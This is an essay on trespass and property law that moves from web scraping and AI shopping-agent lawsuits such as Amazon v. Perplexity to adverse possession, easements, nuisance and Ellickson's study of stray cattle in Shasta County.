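*In the Mood to Exclude* (Atkinson, 2025) breaks the loading of a web page into steps. The visitor's computer looks up the site's numerical address, then exchanges three messages with the server to open a connection. On a secure site, the two machines then agree on how to encrypt what follows. The visitor's computer asks for the page, and the server sends back a copy, starting with the HTML, the code that contains the page's text and structure. An ordinary browser then fetches the images, works out the layout and draws the page on the screen.

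A scraper is a program that collects data from websites automatically. It can extract the prices, names or articles it was built to find from a page's HTML without displaying the page, and it may repeat this millions of times.

The physical invasion consists of electrical or optical signals that make the server use a little processing time, memory and network capacity. The original files stay where they were. Because the server sends out the page, as its owner set it up to do, a request seems closer to knocking on a door than to walking through it. Atkinson disagrees, and argues that a bot able to extract a site's content is already on the site.

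### Junk email and auction listings

In the 1990s CompuServe sold internet access and email accounts, and a company called Cyber Promotions sent bulk advertising to CompuServe's subscribers. CompuServe told Cyber Promotions to stop and installed filters. Cyber Promotions evaded the filters by falsifying the origin of its messages.

In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), a federal judge in Ohio held that electronic signals were tangible enough for trespass to chattels and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the case is decided. Cyber Promotions' email advertisements had damaged no equipment, but they used up disk space and processing power that CompuServe needed for its subscribers, which made the equipment less valuable to the company. Some subscribers paid for the time they spent sorting through the advertisements, and some cancelled their accounts. The judge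 counted the lost goodwill as harm too.

The harm was much smaller in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge let shoppers search the listings of more than 100 auction sites. Its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day, or a little more than once a second, to keep its database current. The two companies failed to agree on a licence because eBay wanted the software to search only when a shopper made a query, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy listings in advance. eBay then blocked 169 IP addresses that it thought Bidder's Edge was using, so Bidder's Edge sent its requests through other computers.

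By eBay's figures, Bidder's Edge accounted for up to 1.53% of the requests eBay received and 1.10% of the data it sent out during certain periods in late 1999. Judge Whyte, in the federal trial court for northern California, granted a preliminary injunction against Bidder's Edge. He thought using even a small part of eBay's capacity deprived eBay of that part. He also thought that if he allowed it, other companies would probably start crawling the site too, until eBay's customers had trouble reaching it.

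About 65 crawlers of that size would have made as many requests as eBay was getting in total. But arguing from what would happen if everyone did the same can make almost any trivial act look seriously harmful. One person walking across a lawn does nothing to the grass, though a thousand a day would kill it. The argument is convincing only if others are likely to follow, and Whyte had little evidence of how many would.

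### Six emails to Intel

Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails over 21 months criticizing how the company treated its staff. Each went to thousands of employees, some to as many as 35,000. He offered to take anyone who asked off his list, and did so. Intel demanded that he stop and tried to block the messages, but he evaded the filters by sending from different computers. Two lower courts ruled that the emails were trespass to chattels and ordered him to stop.

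The California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Hamidi's emails had not damaged Intel's computers or slowed them down. Intel complained about the time its employees spent reading and discussing the emails and its technical staff spent trying to block them. Justice Werdegar, for the majority, replied that this lost time was not an injury to the computers, just as an upsetting letter does not injure the recipient's mailbox. She accepted that a flood of junk mail could impair a server. She read *eBay* as a case about the threat of many crawlers, and said that if Whyte had meant that any use of a server's capacity was enough for trespass, he had misstated California law.

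Epstein, who treats any invasion of land as wrong on its face, had urged the court in a brief to apply the rules for land to servers. Werdegar answered that this would not have helped Intel. California does not treat intangible intrusions on land as trespass unless they do physical damage, which is why the family living beside the new power lines lost their trespass claim in 1996. An email is at least as intangible as an electromagnetic field. She was right about California, but the land rules might have helped Intel more under Oregon's broader rule in *Martin*.

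The dissenters thought the majority had left Intel with no effective right to refuse Hamidi's emails. Justice Brown imagined a political candidate who paints slogans on a rival's campaign cars in washable paint. She wrote that, on the majority's reasoning, the rival could not get an injunction unless the paint did lasting damage to the cars. Justice Mosk compared Hamidi to someone who walks into a company's mailroom, takes over the mail cart and drops leaflets on 30,000 desks.

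Mosk's comparison assumes an entry into a building, which is trespass to land whatever the intruder does with the cart. Brown's is harder to answer because removing paint takes time and money, and most people would say that the painter had interfered with the cars. The majority could reply that painted cars look different until someone cleans them, whereas Intel's computers worked as before. Under the ruling, companies in California cannot use this tort to stop unwanted messages merely because they have told the sender to stop.

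### Gates that are up or down

Computer owners can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 mainly to deal with hacking. The act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what an owner must prove to sue, including a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. That loss need not come from damage to the machine, so the statute can cover entries that would not be trespass under *Hamidi*.

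The main difficulty is the meaning of authorization. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid password to look up a number plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. Police rules allowed searches only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarizes the ruling, people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to see. Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. She worried that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

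Justice Thomas, dissenting, relied on land law, under which someone who is allowed in for one purpose but enters for another is a trespasser. Barrett's test is easier to apply because it depends only on whether someone could open the file, not on why they did. But the Court left open whether a gate must be technical, such as a password, or can also be a written rule. If a sentence in a site's terms of service can close a gate, the test settles much less than it appears to.

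The Ninth Circuit applied the gate metaphor to scraping in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. LinkedIn, which said it was blocking about 95 million scraping attempts a day from all sources, told hiQ by letter to stop. The judges held that hiQ was probably not acting without authorization, because a page that anyone can read without a password has no gate to raise or lower. They also said LinkedIn might still have other claims, including trespass to chattels. But a trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

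### The scrapers arrive

Whyte's prediction about other crawlers looks better now than it did in 2000. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued Bright Data, which scrapes websites and sells the results. In May 2024 Judge Alsup, in the same trial court as Whyte, dismissed the case, partly because X Corp. had said almost nothing specific about how scraping affected its servers. X Corp. later returned with figures on those effects.

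According to Judge Alsup's account in the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), scrapers of all kinds made up only 3% to 5% of the traffic on X overall, but 10% to 20% at some moments and 99% of requests in some parts of the site. Because X assigns particular kinds of request to particular servers, scrapers could overload some machines while others sat idle. They also requested old or obscure posts that X kept in storage that was more expensive to reach. X Corp. said it was buying 10% to 20% more server capacity than it would otherwise need, for more than $100 million a year, and that servers still failed occasionally.

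Alsup let the trespass claim proceed. Under *Hamidi*, X Corp. could not count what it spent on staff and software to keep scrapers out as harm. Bright Data argued that spending on extra servers was no different, since the new servers worked as intended. Alsup answered that the older servers could no longer do their job alone, and that the price of the new ones measured this loss. He had to accept X Corp.'s figures at that stage, so he did not decide whether they were true. For that ruling, Bright Data also did not dispute that X Corp.'s allegations about scrapers in general applied to Bright Data. At a trial, X Corp. would presumably have to show how much of the load came from Bright Data, much as a farmer downwind of several smelters would have to show whose lead was in the soil.

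The harm test does not measure how serious an intrusion is. Alsup distinguished a 2020 ruling in WhatsApp's case against NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware had passed through WhatsApp's servers on its way to about 1,400 phones. The judge in that case dismissed the trespass claim because the servers had kept working normally, so WhatsApp had to rely on its other claims.

X Corp. had less success with its claims about the copying and resale of posts. Users keep the copyright in their posts and give X Corp. only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup had ruled in May that the company could not disclaim copyright and then use state law to stop others from copying, because this would interfere with users' right to share their own posts, with fair use and with the public's freedom to copy facts. The federal Copyright Act therefore displaces the state-law claim, which lawyers call preemption. Alsup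 rejected the claims again in November, according to internetcases' *X can claim trespass to chattel in data scraping case*. X Corp. could therefore sue over what scraping did to its servers but not over the copying.

Another judge in the same district was more receptive to a similar complaint. In June 2025, Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in state court in San Francisco, alleging that it had scraped Reddit's forums to train the chatbot Claude. Reddit's five claims included trespass to chattels. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) reports that Judge Thompson disagreed on 30 March 2026 and sent the case back. She held that each claim contained an "extra element" beyond copying. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026) identifies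 this element in the trespass claim as the allegation that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes her description of part of the complaint as "technical trespass and server impairment".

Thompson decided which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic had trespassed. The San Francisco judges have to follow *Hamidi*, so Reddit will need evidence that the scraping impaired its servers. Getting past a safeguard may show that a visitor was unwelcome, but not that the visitor harmed the servers.

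### Who enters when an assistant shops?

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's own computer then makes the requests to Amazon.

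Amazon objected that the Assistant did not identify itself. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon's complaint alleges it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California statute. Its lawyers wrote that Perplexity's "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025), but they did not sue for the tort of trespass.

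On 9 March 2026 Judge Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had not. Amazon could rely on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have shared their passwords with it. The judges gave the example of someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw the borrower out despite the friend's permission.

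The Ninth Circuit vacated Chesney's injunction on 4 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity or the Assistant, had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the Assistant didn't qualify because the CFAA covers access by a person and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges added that they had to resolve doubts against liability because the CFAA is a criminal statute, and that under Amazon's theory, customers might be committing a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had sent messages on Facebook without going through a user's machine.

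At the hearing, Judge Tung had suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, thinks the court understood the technology correctly. EFF argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

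That account of how the messages travel is accurate, but Amazon's objection had little to do with their route. If Perplexity ran the same browser in its own data centre, it could make the same clicks for the same customer but would be much more likely to lose. The distinction is easy to check and easy to design around, like the 467-foot spacing rule for Texas wells, and WSGR already advises AI companies to avoid direct connections with other people's sites. The court left room for a different result where a developer has more control over its agent. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) predicts that this will matter more as agents become more autonomous.

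The judges said that they were not deciding any tort claims. Calling the Assistant a tool would probably help Perplexity less in tort, since people can trespass on land by causing a thing to enter it, as Steenberg did with the mobile home. Perplexity could still argue that the customer caused the entry. Proving harm would be a bigger problem for Amazon, because an assistant looking for one product may put no more strain on a server than the customer would. In its request for the injunction, Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. Cooley reports that the judges found the evidence for this weak and abstract, and a poor choice would not be an injury to the servers under *Hamidi* anyway.

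Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, according to Yona (2026). MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon as saying that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter. The Ninth Circuit denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorized agents violated the conditions of use those customers had accepted.

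Constantin (2026) points out in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. A contract claim doesn't require harm to a server, which makes it attractive after *Hamidi*. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and Amazon's customers are the people who most clearly agreed to its conditions.

### A sign that any program can read

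In 1994, before these lawsuits, the Dutch software engineer Martijn Koster proposed a convention for marking the parts of a website that crawlers should leave alone. The site's owner publishes a text file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that particular crawlers, or all crawlers, should not fetch. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips those pages. If a crawler ignores the file, the server still sends the pages unless the owner has installed something else to stop it. The internet's standards body published a formal version in 2022, which states that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

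The robots.txt convention partly solves the problem raised by the household lamp, where nobody could ask permission each time light crossed a boundary. A website owner can use one file to give or refuse permission to thousands of visitors with little effort, and a program can follow it without legal advice. The owner can also admit a search engine while refusing a company that collects training data.

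The legal force of robots.txt is uncertain. Such a notice matters more on the public web than a "keep out" sign does on land, because anyone may visit a website until its owner objects, whereas strangers must respect a land boundary even without a sign. eBay used robots.txt, and an operator whose crawler ignores the file will struggle to claim they didn't know the owner's wishes. But in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a copyright dispute, a federal judge in New York ruled in late 2025 that the file does not control access to a site, and compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. In California, ignoring the file is probably not trespass to chattels if the crawler does not strain the server.

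The file also depends on programs identifying themselves, which they normally do by sending a short label, called a user-agent string, with each request. Ropes & Gray note that Perplexity declined to use one that would identify its agent. If an assistant looks like an ordinary browser, the site cannot apply a separate rule to it. It is also not obvious that an assistant fetching one page for one person should count as a crawler, since Koster was thinking of programs that roam the web by themselves.

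### How much should an owner be able to refuse?

Atkinson wants courts to give website owners a much stronger right to exclude. He argues that judges have focused on a site's content, which the owner keeps when someone copies it, and have overlooked the website as a whole, including its domain name and servers. He compares a scraper to someone who searches a stranger's backpack and copies a poem. The owner still has the poem, but should not have to put up with the search. He also points out that the Restatement covers impairment of a chattel's value as well as its condition. If people get their answers from a chatbot and stop visiting the sites it was trained on, those sites lose the advertising and subscriptions that made them worth running.

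Atkinson's best argument is the one about value, because it relies on wording from the Restatement that the *Hamidi* majority repeated. But the loss he describes comes mostly from what AI companies do with the copies. A rival who read the same pages by hand and published good summaries could take away just as many readers without using the server in any unusual way. And the more a claim depends on copying, the more likely a judge is to hold that copyright law displaces it, as Alsup held in X Corp.'s case. The backpack example is weaker, since Atkinson concedes that lawyers disagree about whether a harmless search of a backpack is trespass to chattels.

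Critics worry that owners would overuse a stronger right. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that server operators need to be able to fend off attacks, but predicts that they "will overclaim any legally backed prerogative they have". If every site could set binding conditions of entry, ordinary people would risk liability whenever they visited one without checking the terms. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed jointly with the Knight First Amendment Institute in the Perplexity case, warns that broad liability would deter journalists and researchers, who often collect data that companies don't want them to have.

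Atkinson would protect only owners who have put up a sufficient technical barrier, such as Cloudflare's bot-blocking service. He considers a pop-up asking visitors to log in inadequate. He also allows for exceptions and does not want to make scraping a crime. Requiring a serious barrier would address much of Goldman's worry about visitors who break a rule by accident, because people seldom get past such a barrier without meaning to. It would help the journalists less, because a company can block them as easily as it blocks a scraper. Intel had also tried to block Hamidi, a former employee, and if getting around a block had been enough for liability, the company could have stopped him from criticizing it to its staff.

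## Can a boundary move because nobody objects?

Landowners often say nothing for years when someone crosses their boundary, and they can lose rights as a result. The Jacques had already lost land this way, through adverse possession. Under that rule, an occupier who has treated land as their own for a period set by statute becomes its owner without paying the former owner.

Adverse possession grew out of time limits on lawsuits. An owner who wants to remove an occupier has to sue within a set period, which is ten years in Washington State and was twelve in England for more than a century. After that the owner can no longer make the occupier leave, so courts treat the occupier as the owner.

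### A fence two metres over the line

Suppose a homeowner puts up a garden fence two metres inside the neighbour's land. The boundary is 30 metres long, so the fence encloses 60 square metres that belong to the neighbour. To keep the strip, the homeowner has to show that their possession was:

- actual, which means physically using the strip. In a garden, mowing the grass and planting shrubs should do.
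- open, so that an owner who went to look would see it. A fence easily passes.
- exclusive, which it is if the fence keeps the neighbour out.
- hostile. *Reymore v. Tharp*, a Washington case, quotes the state's Supreme Court as saying that this "does not mean animosity", only that the occupier holds the land as an owner would. If the neighbour had said, "Leave it there until I need the space," the homeowner would have been there by permission and the ten years would not have started.
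- continuous for the whole period.

The fence meets the test of openness too easily, because it is in plain view but nobody can tell that it is in the wrong place without checking the boundary. The neighbour can lose 60 square metres by assuming that an ordinary-looking fence is in the right place. Courts are more forgiving of an owner's silence when the occupation itself is out of sight. In *Marengo Cave Co. v. Ross* (1937), Indiana's Supreme Court held that a company had not gained ownership of part of a cave under a neighbour's land, although it had been showing tourists round the cave for more than forty years.

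In *Tacking*, Dunn lists much the same elements for Washington today. The state's courts used to require good faith too, but its Supreme Court decided in 1984 that the occupier's beliefs were irrelevant.

### A row of houses on the wrong lots

By 1932 a man named McCall was living in a house on the shore of Hood Canal, Washington. His deed described a 50-foot-wide lot, but the house stood on the next lot to the east. Several of his neighbours had the same problem. Later owners bought and sold the house with the same mistaken description, and one of them, wanting to build a dock, paid for a survey that wrongly confirmed the description. The Kuntos bought the house in 1959.

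The next year the Howards, who lived two houses away, ordered their own survey and discovered the error. On paper, the Howards owned the land under the Moyers' house, and the Moyers owned the land under the Kuntos'. The Howards gave the Moyers the title to the land under the Moyers' house, received the paper title to the Kuntos' land in exchange, and then sued the Kuntos for that land.

The trial judge ruled for the Howards. The Kuntos had been there for less than a year, and he would not let them add their predecessors' years to their own, a practice called tacking. He also thought that people who used the house only in summer had not possessed the land continuously.

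In *Howard v. Kunto* (1970), Judge Pearson of the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge on both continuity and tacking. Possession is continuous if people use the land as its owners ordinarily would, which for a beach house means in summer. Tacking, or adding together the years of successive occupiers, requires "privity", a legal link between one occupier and the next. The usual link is a deed that covers at least part of the occupied land, but the Kuntos' deed covered none of it. Pearson thought a reasonable connection was enough, because the requirement was meant to stop a series of squatters from combining their years, and these occupiers were buyers who had paid for what they thought was their home.

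He also pointed out that surveying the irregular shoreline was difficult and expensive, so it was unreasonable to expect every buyer to check. If the Howards had won, the Kuntos would have been left with a deed to the next lot west, where another family presumably lived, and the same dispute could have started there. The rule let everyone stay where they were. The lawsuit took ten years, a delay the judge called largely inexcusable.

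### Gaining a use instead of the land

A neighbour who drives across a strip every day without fencing it uses the land but does not possess it. Long use of this kind can create an easement by prescription. Casanova (2001), in *The Possibility and Consequences of the Recognition of Prescriptive Avigation Easements*, explains that the owner keeps the title but must allow that one use. The elements are similar to those of adverse possession, except that the driver need not keep the owner out.

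This rule grew out of an English statute of 1275, which barred challenges to possession that went back to 1189, the year Richard I became king. Judges applied the same date to easements. Eventually nobody could prove use that old, so judges presumed that any use that had lasted twenty years had gone on since 1189. Owners could still defeat a claim by showing that the use had started later. Judges then presumed instead that an earlier owner had granted the right in a document since lost, even if the current owner could prove that no such document had existed.

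Stahl (2018), in *The Trespass/Nuisance Divide and the Law of Easements*, argues that courts still rely on fictions like this. They treat the right to exclude as absolute, so when they think a neighbour's need for access matters more, they have to pretend that the owner agreed. Stahl would prefer them to weigh the two interests openly, as they do in nuisance cases. The fictions can also leave land with no way out, as in *Othen v. Rosier* (1950). A Texas landowner had crossed a neighbour's property for fifty years to reach a public road, but the property's owners used the same route, so the court took his crossings to be by permission.

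Giving a neighbour permission therefore preserves an owner's right to stop them later. An owner who says nothing may lose that right, which is hard on people who stay silent to be polite.

Many American states also recognize boundary by acquiescence, which does not depend on hostility. If both neighbours treat a visible line, such as an old fence, as the boundary for long enough, courts will hold them to it whatever the deeds say. Silence is better evidence of agreement here because both sides have acted as if the line were the boundary. The rule would cover the garden fence if both households had treated it as the boundary, but not if they always knew it was only there to keep a dog in.

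### The confectioner and the doctor

The machinery in *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), the dispute that Coase used as an example, was a pair of large mortars for pounding ingredients. The confectioner kept them in a London kitchen whose back wall was also the doctor's garden wall, and the doctor had built the consulting room against it. When the doctor sued, the confectioner replied that he had used the mortars for more than twenty years and had gained a right to make the noise. (isurv's *Sturges v Bridgman* gives the figure as more than 60 years, but twenty would have been enough.)

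The Court of Appeal ruled for the doctor. Until he built the room, the noise had bothered hardly anyone. The only complaint mentioned came from an invalid lady who, about thirty years earlier, had asked the confectioner not to use the mortars before eight in the morning. Lord Justice Thesiger thought this too trifling to have supported a lawsuit. He reasoned that prescription depends on the owner's consent or acquiescence, and that putting up with something is not consent when the owner can neither block it nor sue over it.

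He compared noise with other things that cross boundaries:

| What crosses | Can the neighbour block it? | Can the neighbour sue? | Can long use create a right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on its way to a window | Yes, by building | No | Yes, in England |
| Water running onto the land | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise | Not in practice | Once it is a nuisance | Only from then on |
| Wind, or groundwater in no known channel | Not in practice | No | No |

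The twenty years therefore run from when the noise becomes a nuisance. Thesiger's reasoning applies to every kind of crossing in this section. Prescription and adverse possession treat silence as consent, which is fair only if the owner could have noticed the crossing and done something about it.

The confectioner had been there first, but that was no defence either. His lawyers warned that, if it weren't, anyone could build a house among the tanneries of Bermondsey or next to a blacksmith's isolated forge and shut them down. Thesiger answered that what would be a nuisance in fashionable Belgrave Square would not necessarily be one in Bermondsey, so an established industrial district had some protection. The blacksmith had less, but he could have bought enough land around the forge to keep the noise away from other people. If being there first were a defence, a neighbour could do nothing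 to stop him from permanently limiting the use of their land.

This answer works for the blacksmith but is harsher on the confectioner, who could hardly have bought the surrounding gardens in central London. The doctor could perhaps have put his consulting room somewhere quieter, but the opposite rule would have let the confectioner control a neighbour's garden without paying, merely because he started first. In *Coventry v. Lawrence*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that someone can acquire a right to make noise if the noise has been a nuisance for long enough. American legislatures have done more to protect whoever came first, at least in the countryside. Every state has a right-to-farm law that gives established farms some protection against nuisance claims.

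### Sunlight in London and Miami Beach

Under the English doctrine of ancient lights, an owner whose window has received light across a neighbour's land for twenty years can gain a right to go on receiving it. The neighbour has no ground to sue over the window, but can object by putting up a wall to block the light before the twenty years are up. This is expensive, particularly for someone who does not yet want to build anything. Since 1959, English owners have been able to register a notice instead, which the law treats as if it were a wall.

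American courts rejected ancient lights. In Miami Beach, the owners of the Fontainebleau Hotel began building a 14-storey addition, 160 feet high and 416 feet long, twenty feet from the boundary with the Eden Roc. In winter, its shadow would cover the Eden Roc's swimming pool and sunbathing areas from about two in the afternoon. A judge ordered work to stop, on the principle that nobody may use property to injure someone else. He mentioned evidence that the Fontainebleau's owners had chosen the site out of malice, but thought this was hardly enough to justify the order by itself.

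In *Fontainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc.* (1959), a Florida appeals court reversed an order that had stopped a hotel from building an addition that would shade the pool next door. The court held that the rule against using property to injure a neighbour protects only the neighbour's legal rights, and it found no American decision recognizing a right to light across a neighbour's land without a contract or statute. It said a useful building was lawful even if the owner built it partly out of spite. If the public wanted sunny beaches, the court added, it could change the zoning rules.

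The Eden Roc had opened only in 1955, but its owners relied on more than twenty years of sunlight enjoyed by earlier owners of the site. Under Thesiger's test, that sunlight was a weak basis for a right, because the Fontainebleau's owners could have blocked it earlier only by building earlier, and leaving a plot empty is very little evidence that its owner agrees never to build there.

### Can an airport gain a flight path by using it?

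American judges disagree about this. Because *Causby* requires interference with the use of the land, landowners may have nothing to sue over for years.

The family in *Drennen v. County of Ventura* (1974) had owned land near a California airport since 1945 but had never used it. The court held that an easement requires "an actionable invasion" of the owner's rights, and that flights could not interfere with the family's use of the land because the family was not using it.

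Later California decisions favoured the airports. Casanova describes a hotel near the Los Angeles airport where, by June 1967, the noise was bad enough for the city to owe compensation. Nobody sued within the state's five-year limit, so in June 1972 the city gained an easement. In *Baker v. Burbank-Glendale-Pasadena Airport Authority* (1990), a similar easement defeated the neighbours' claims for nuisance, for a taking and for emotional distress. An airport in California therefore gains the right only if its flights are bad enough to entitle the neighbours to compensation, which it no longer owes once the time limit for suing has passed.

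In Oregon, the plaintiffs in *Christie v. Miller* (1986) argued that the use of an airstrip was not continuous because planes do not take off and land all the time. The court rejected this argument because the plaintiffs had known about the flights since 1970. West Virginia's highest court had taken the opposite view of flight easements in 1981, partly because it could not see how to define one when the number and type of aircraft keep changing.

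Connecticut's judges came closest to Thesiger's reasoning. Westchester County owns an airport on the New York side of the state border, and planes using one runway pass low over Connecticut. Trees there grew into the approach path, and in 1989 the FAA in effect shortened the usable runway by about 1,350 feet. The county claimed that about forty years of flights had given it an easement, and asked to cut the trees back. A federal trial judge agreed in *County of Westchester v. Town of Greenwich, Conn* (1992), which reports between a dozen and 80 flights a day on that runway.

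In *County of Westchester v. Town of Greenwich* (1993), the Supreme Court of Connecticut rejected the county's claim. State law requires fifteen years of use that the owner could have sued to stop, and federal law prevents landowners from getting an injunction against planes in navigable airspace. The county argued that the landowners could still have sued for compensation, as the Causbys did. But the flights had not interfered with anyone's use of the land, although the approach path came within 17 feet of the ground on one property. The owners had no reason to sue, so the court did not hold their failure to object against them.

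Some owners object without going to court. Quimbee's *Fiese v. Sitorius* describes a Nebraska couple who, in 1992, put a haystack 30 feet wide and 15 feet high in the path of planes that had been crossing their farm since 1969. The airstrip's owner claimed an easement and lost at trial.

### Twenty-three hectares in Berkshire

The Grahams, who farmed in Berkshire, grazed animals on 23 hectares of neighbouring land under an agreement with its owner, a company called Pye. When the agreement ended in December 1983, Pye told them to leave. It refused to renew because it hoped to get planning permission and thought grazing might hurt its chances. In 1984 it sold them one cut of the grass for £1,100. The Grahams then wrote to ask for another agreement, which they would have paid for, but received no reply and went on farming.

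The judge who first heard the case, the future Lord Neuberger, ruled that after twelve years the land belonged to the Grahams, though he called the result "illogical and disproportionate". The Court of Appeal reversed his ruling, but the House of Lords restored it in 2002. Pye valued its loss at more than £10 million. The government valued the land at £785,000 as of 1996, when the twelve years ended, and £2.5 million as of 2002.

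Pye complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the United Kingdom had failed to protect its property. A first panel agreed by four votes to three, but in *J.A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd v. the United Kingdom* (2007) a larger panel ruled against Pye by ten to seven. The majority saw the law as a control on the use of land rather than a confiscation, which would normally require compensation. The rules were older than Pye's ownership, and Pye could have stopped the time limit from running by asking for rent or starting a lawsuit. The value of the land made no difference, because a time limit has to apply to large claims as well as small ones.

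Pye had plainly noticed the Grahams and could easily have objected, so it was fair to count its silence against it. The size of the penalty is harder to defend. The law could instead have denied Pye twelve years' rent, or made the Grahams buy the land at a price set by a court. Lord Bingham, one of the judges in the House of Lords, found it hard to see why the Grahams should not pay at least some compensation.

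### Why should time change who owns something?

The best reasons for adverse possession are practical. Witnesses die and documents disappear, so a dispute over a fence is much harder to decide after forty years than after four. People also build, borrow and sell on the assumption that land belongs to whoever has long treated it as theirs, as the owners on Hood Canal did. If an owner has vanished, the rule lets someone else use and sell the land.

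Other arguments concern what people feel. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that something a person has long enjoyed "takes root in your being", however they came by it. The law professor Jeffrey Stake has connected this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Suppose the strip behind the garden fence is worth 100 to either household, and losses feel twice as large as gains. If the gardener had to give it back, the loss would feel like 200, while the neighbour, who had forgotten about it, would gain only 100. This argument suits forgotten land, but it applies poorly to Pye, which had wanted to develop the site and surely felt its loss.

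The obvious objection is that the rule can reward people who knew they were taking someone else's land. Requiring good faith would deal with that, but courts would then have to decide what someone believed decades earlier, and one of the main reasons for the rule was to avoid relying on stale evidence. A second objection is that some owners cannot keep watch over their land, perhaps because they are ill or live abroad. England's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, conceded in 1998 that adverse possession is not always easy to detect and that a blameless owner can lose land. It also thought the practical case for the rule was much weaker where a public register records who owns the land.

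### A letter before the land is lost

Under the Land Registration Act 2002, occupying registered land in England and Wales no longer defeats the owner's title by itself, however long it lasts. After ten years a squatter may apply to become the registered owner, and the Land Registry notifies the current owner. If the owner objects, the application normally fails. The owner then has two years to remove the squatter or reach an agreement. If the owner does neither, the squatter can apply again and will usually succeed. Estates Gazette's *PP 2007/57* (2007) notes that squatters can still rely on the old rule if they had completed twelve years of occupation by 12 October 2003, the day before the change took effect.

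Under the Act, Pye would have received a letter and could have kept its land by answering it. Ignoring a letter about a claim to your land is much better evidence of consent than failing to notice a fence. The letter still has to reach the owner, who may have moved without telling the registry.

The Act makes an exception that covers many misplaced fences. A neighbour who reasonably believed for ten years that a strip along an unsettled boundary was theirs can gain it even if the owner objects. The homeowner with the extra two metres might therefore keep them if the mistake was honest, but not if they took the land deliberately. The Act does not require a warning before someone gains an easement, so a neighbour in England can still acquire a right of way or a right to light after twenty years without anyone writing to the owner.

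## How do neighbours settle boundary disputes without courts?

Neighbours deal with most misplaced fences by coming to an arrangement or putting up with them, without involving a judge or a land registry. The best-known study of how they do this began as a test of Coase's story about a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Robert Ellickson, then a law professor at Stanford, chose Shasta County in northern California because lawmakers had changed the liability rule for stray cattle there, and he wanted to see whether people behaved differently afterwards.

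### Two laws for the same cow

Most of the county's countryside is "open range", where cattle owners are generally not liable for damage done by animals that wander onto unfenced land. In "closed range" they are liable however careful they were. Since 1945 the county's elected supervisors have been able to close the range area by area, and by 1981 they had closed 28 areas. One of these, closed in 1973, covered 56 square miles. Its southern edge was a straight line eight miles long, and hardly any of the people who had asked for the closure lived near that line. Landowners on either side of it were therefore under different laws for reasons that had little to do with them, so it was a good place to look for any effect of the law.

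Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, reports 73 interviews, most of them from the summer of 1982. He spoke to 28 landowners: 11 cattle ranchers, 4 farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small rural properties that mostly belonged to newcomers. He also interviewed people who dealt with stray cattle in their work, such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He did not choose the landowners at random, and thought they were probably older, richer and more active in local affairs than their neighbours, so he checked their accounts against court files and aerial photographs.

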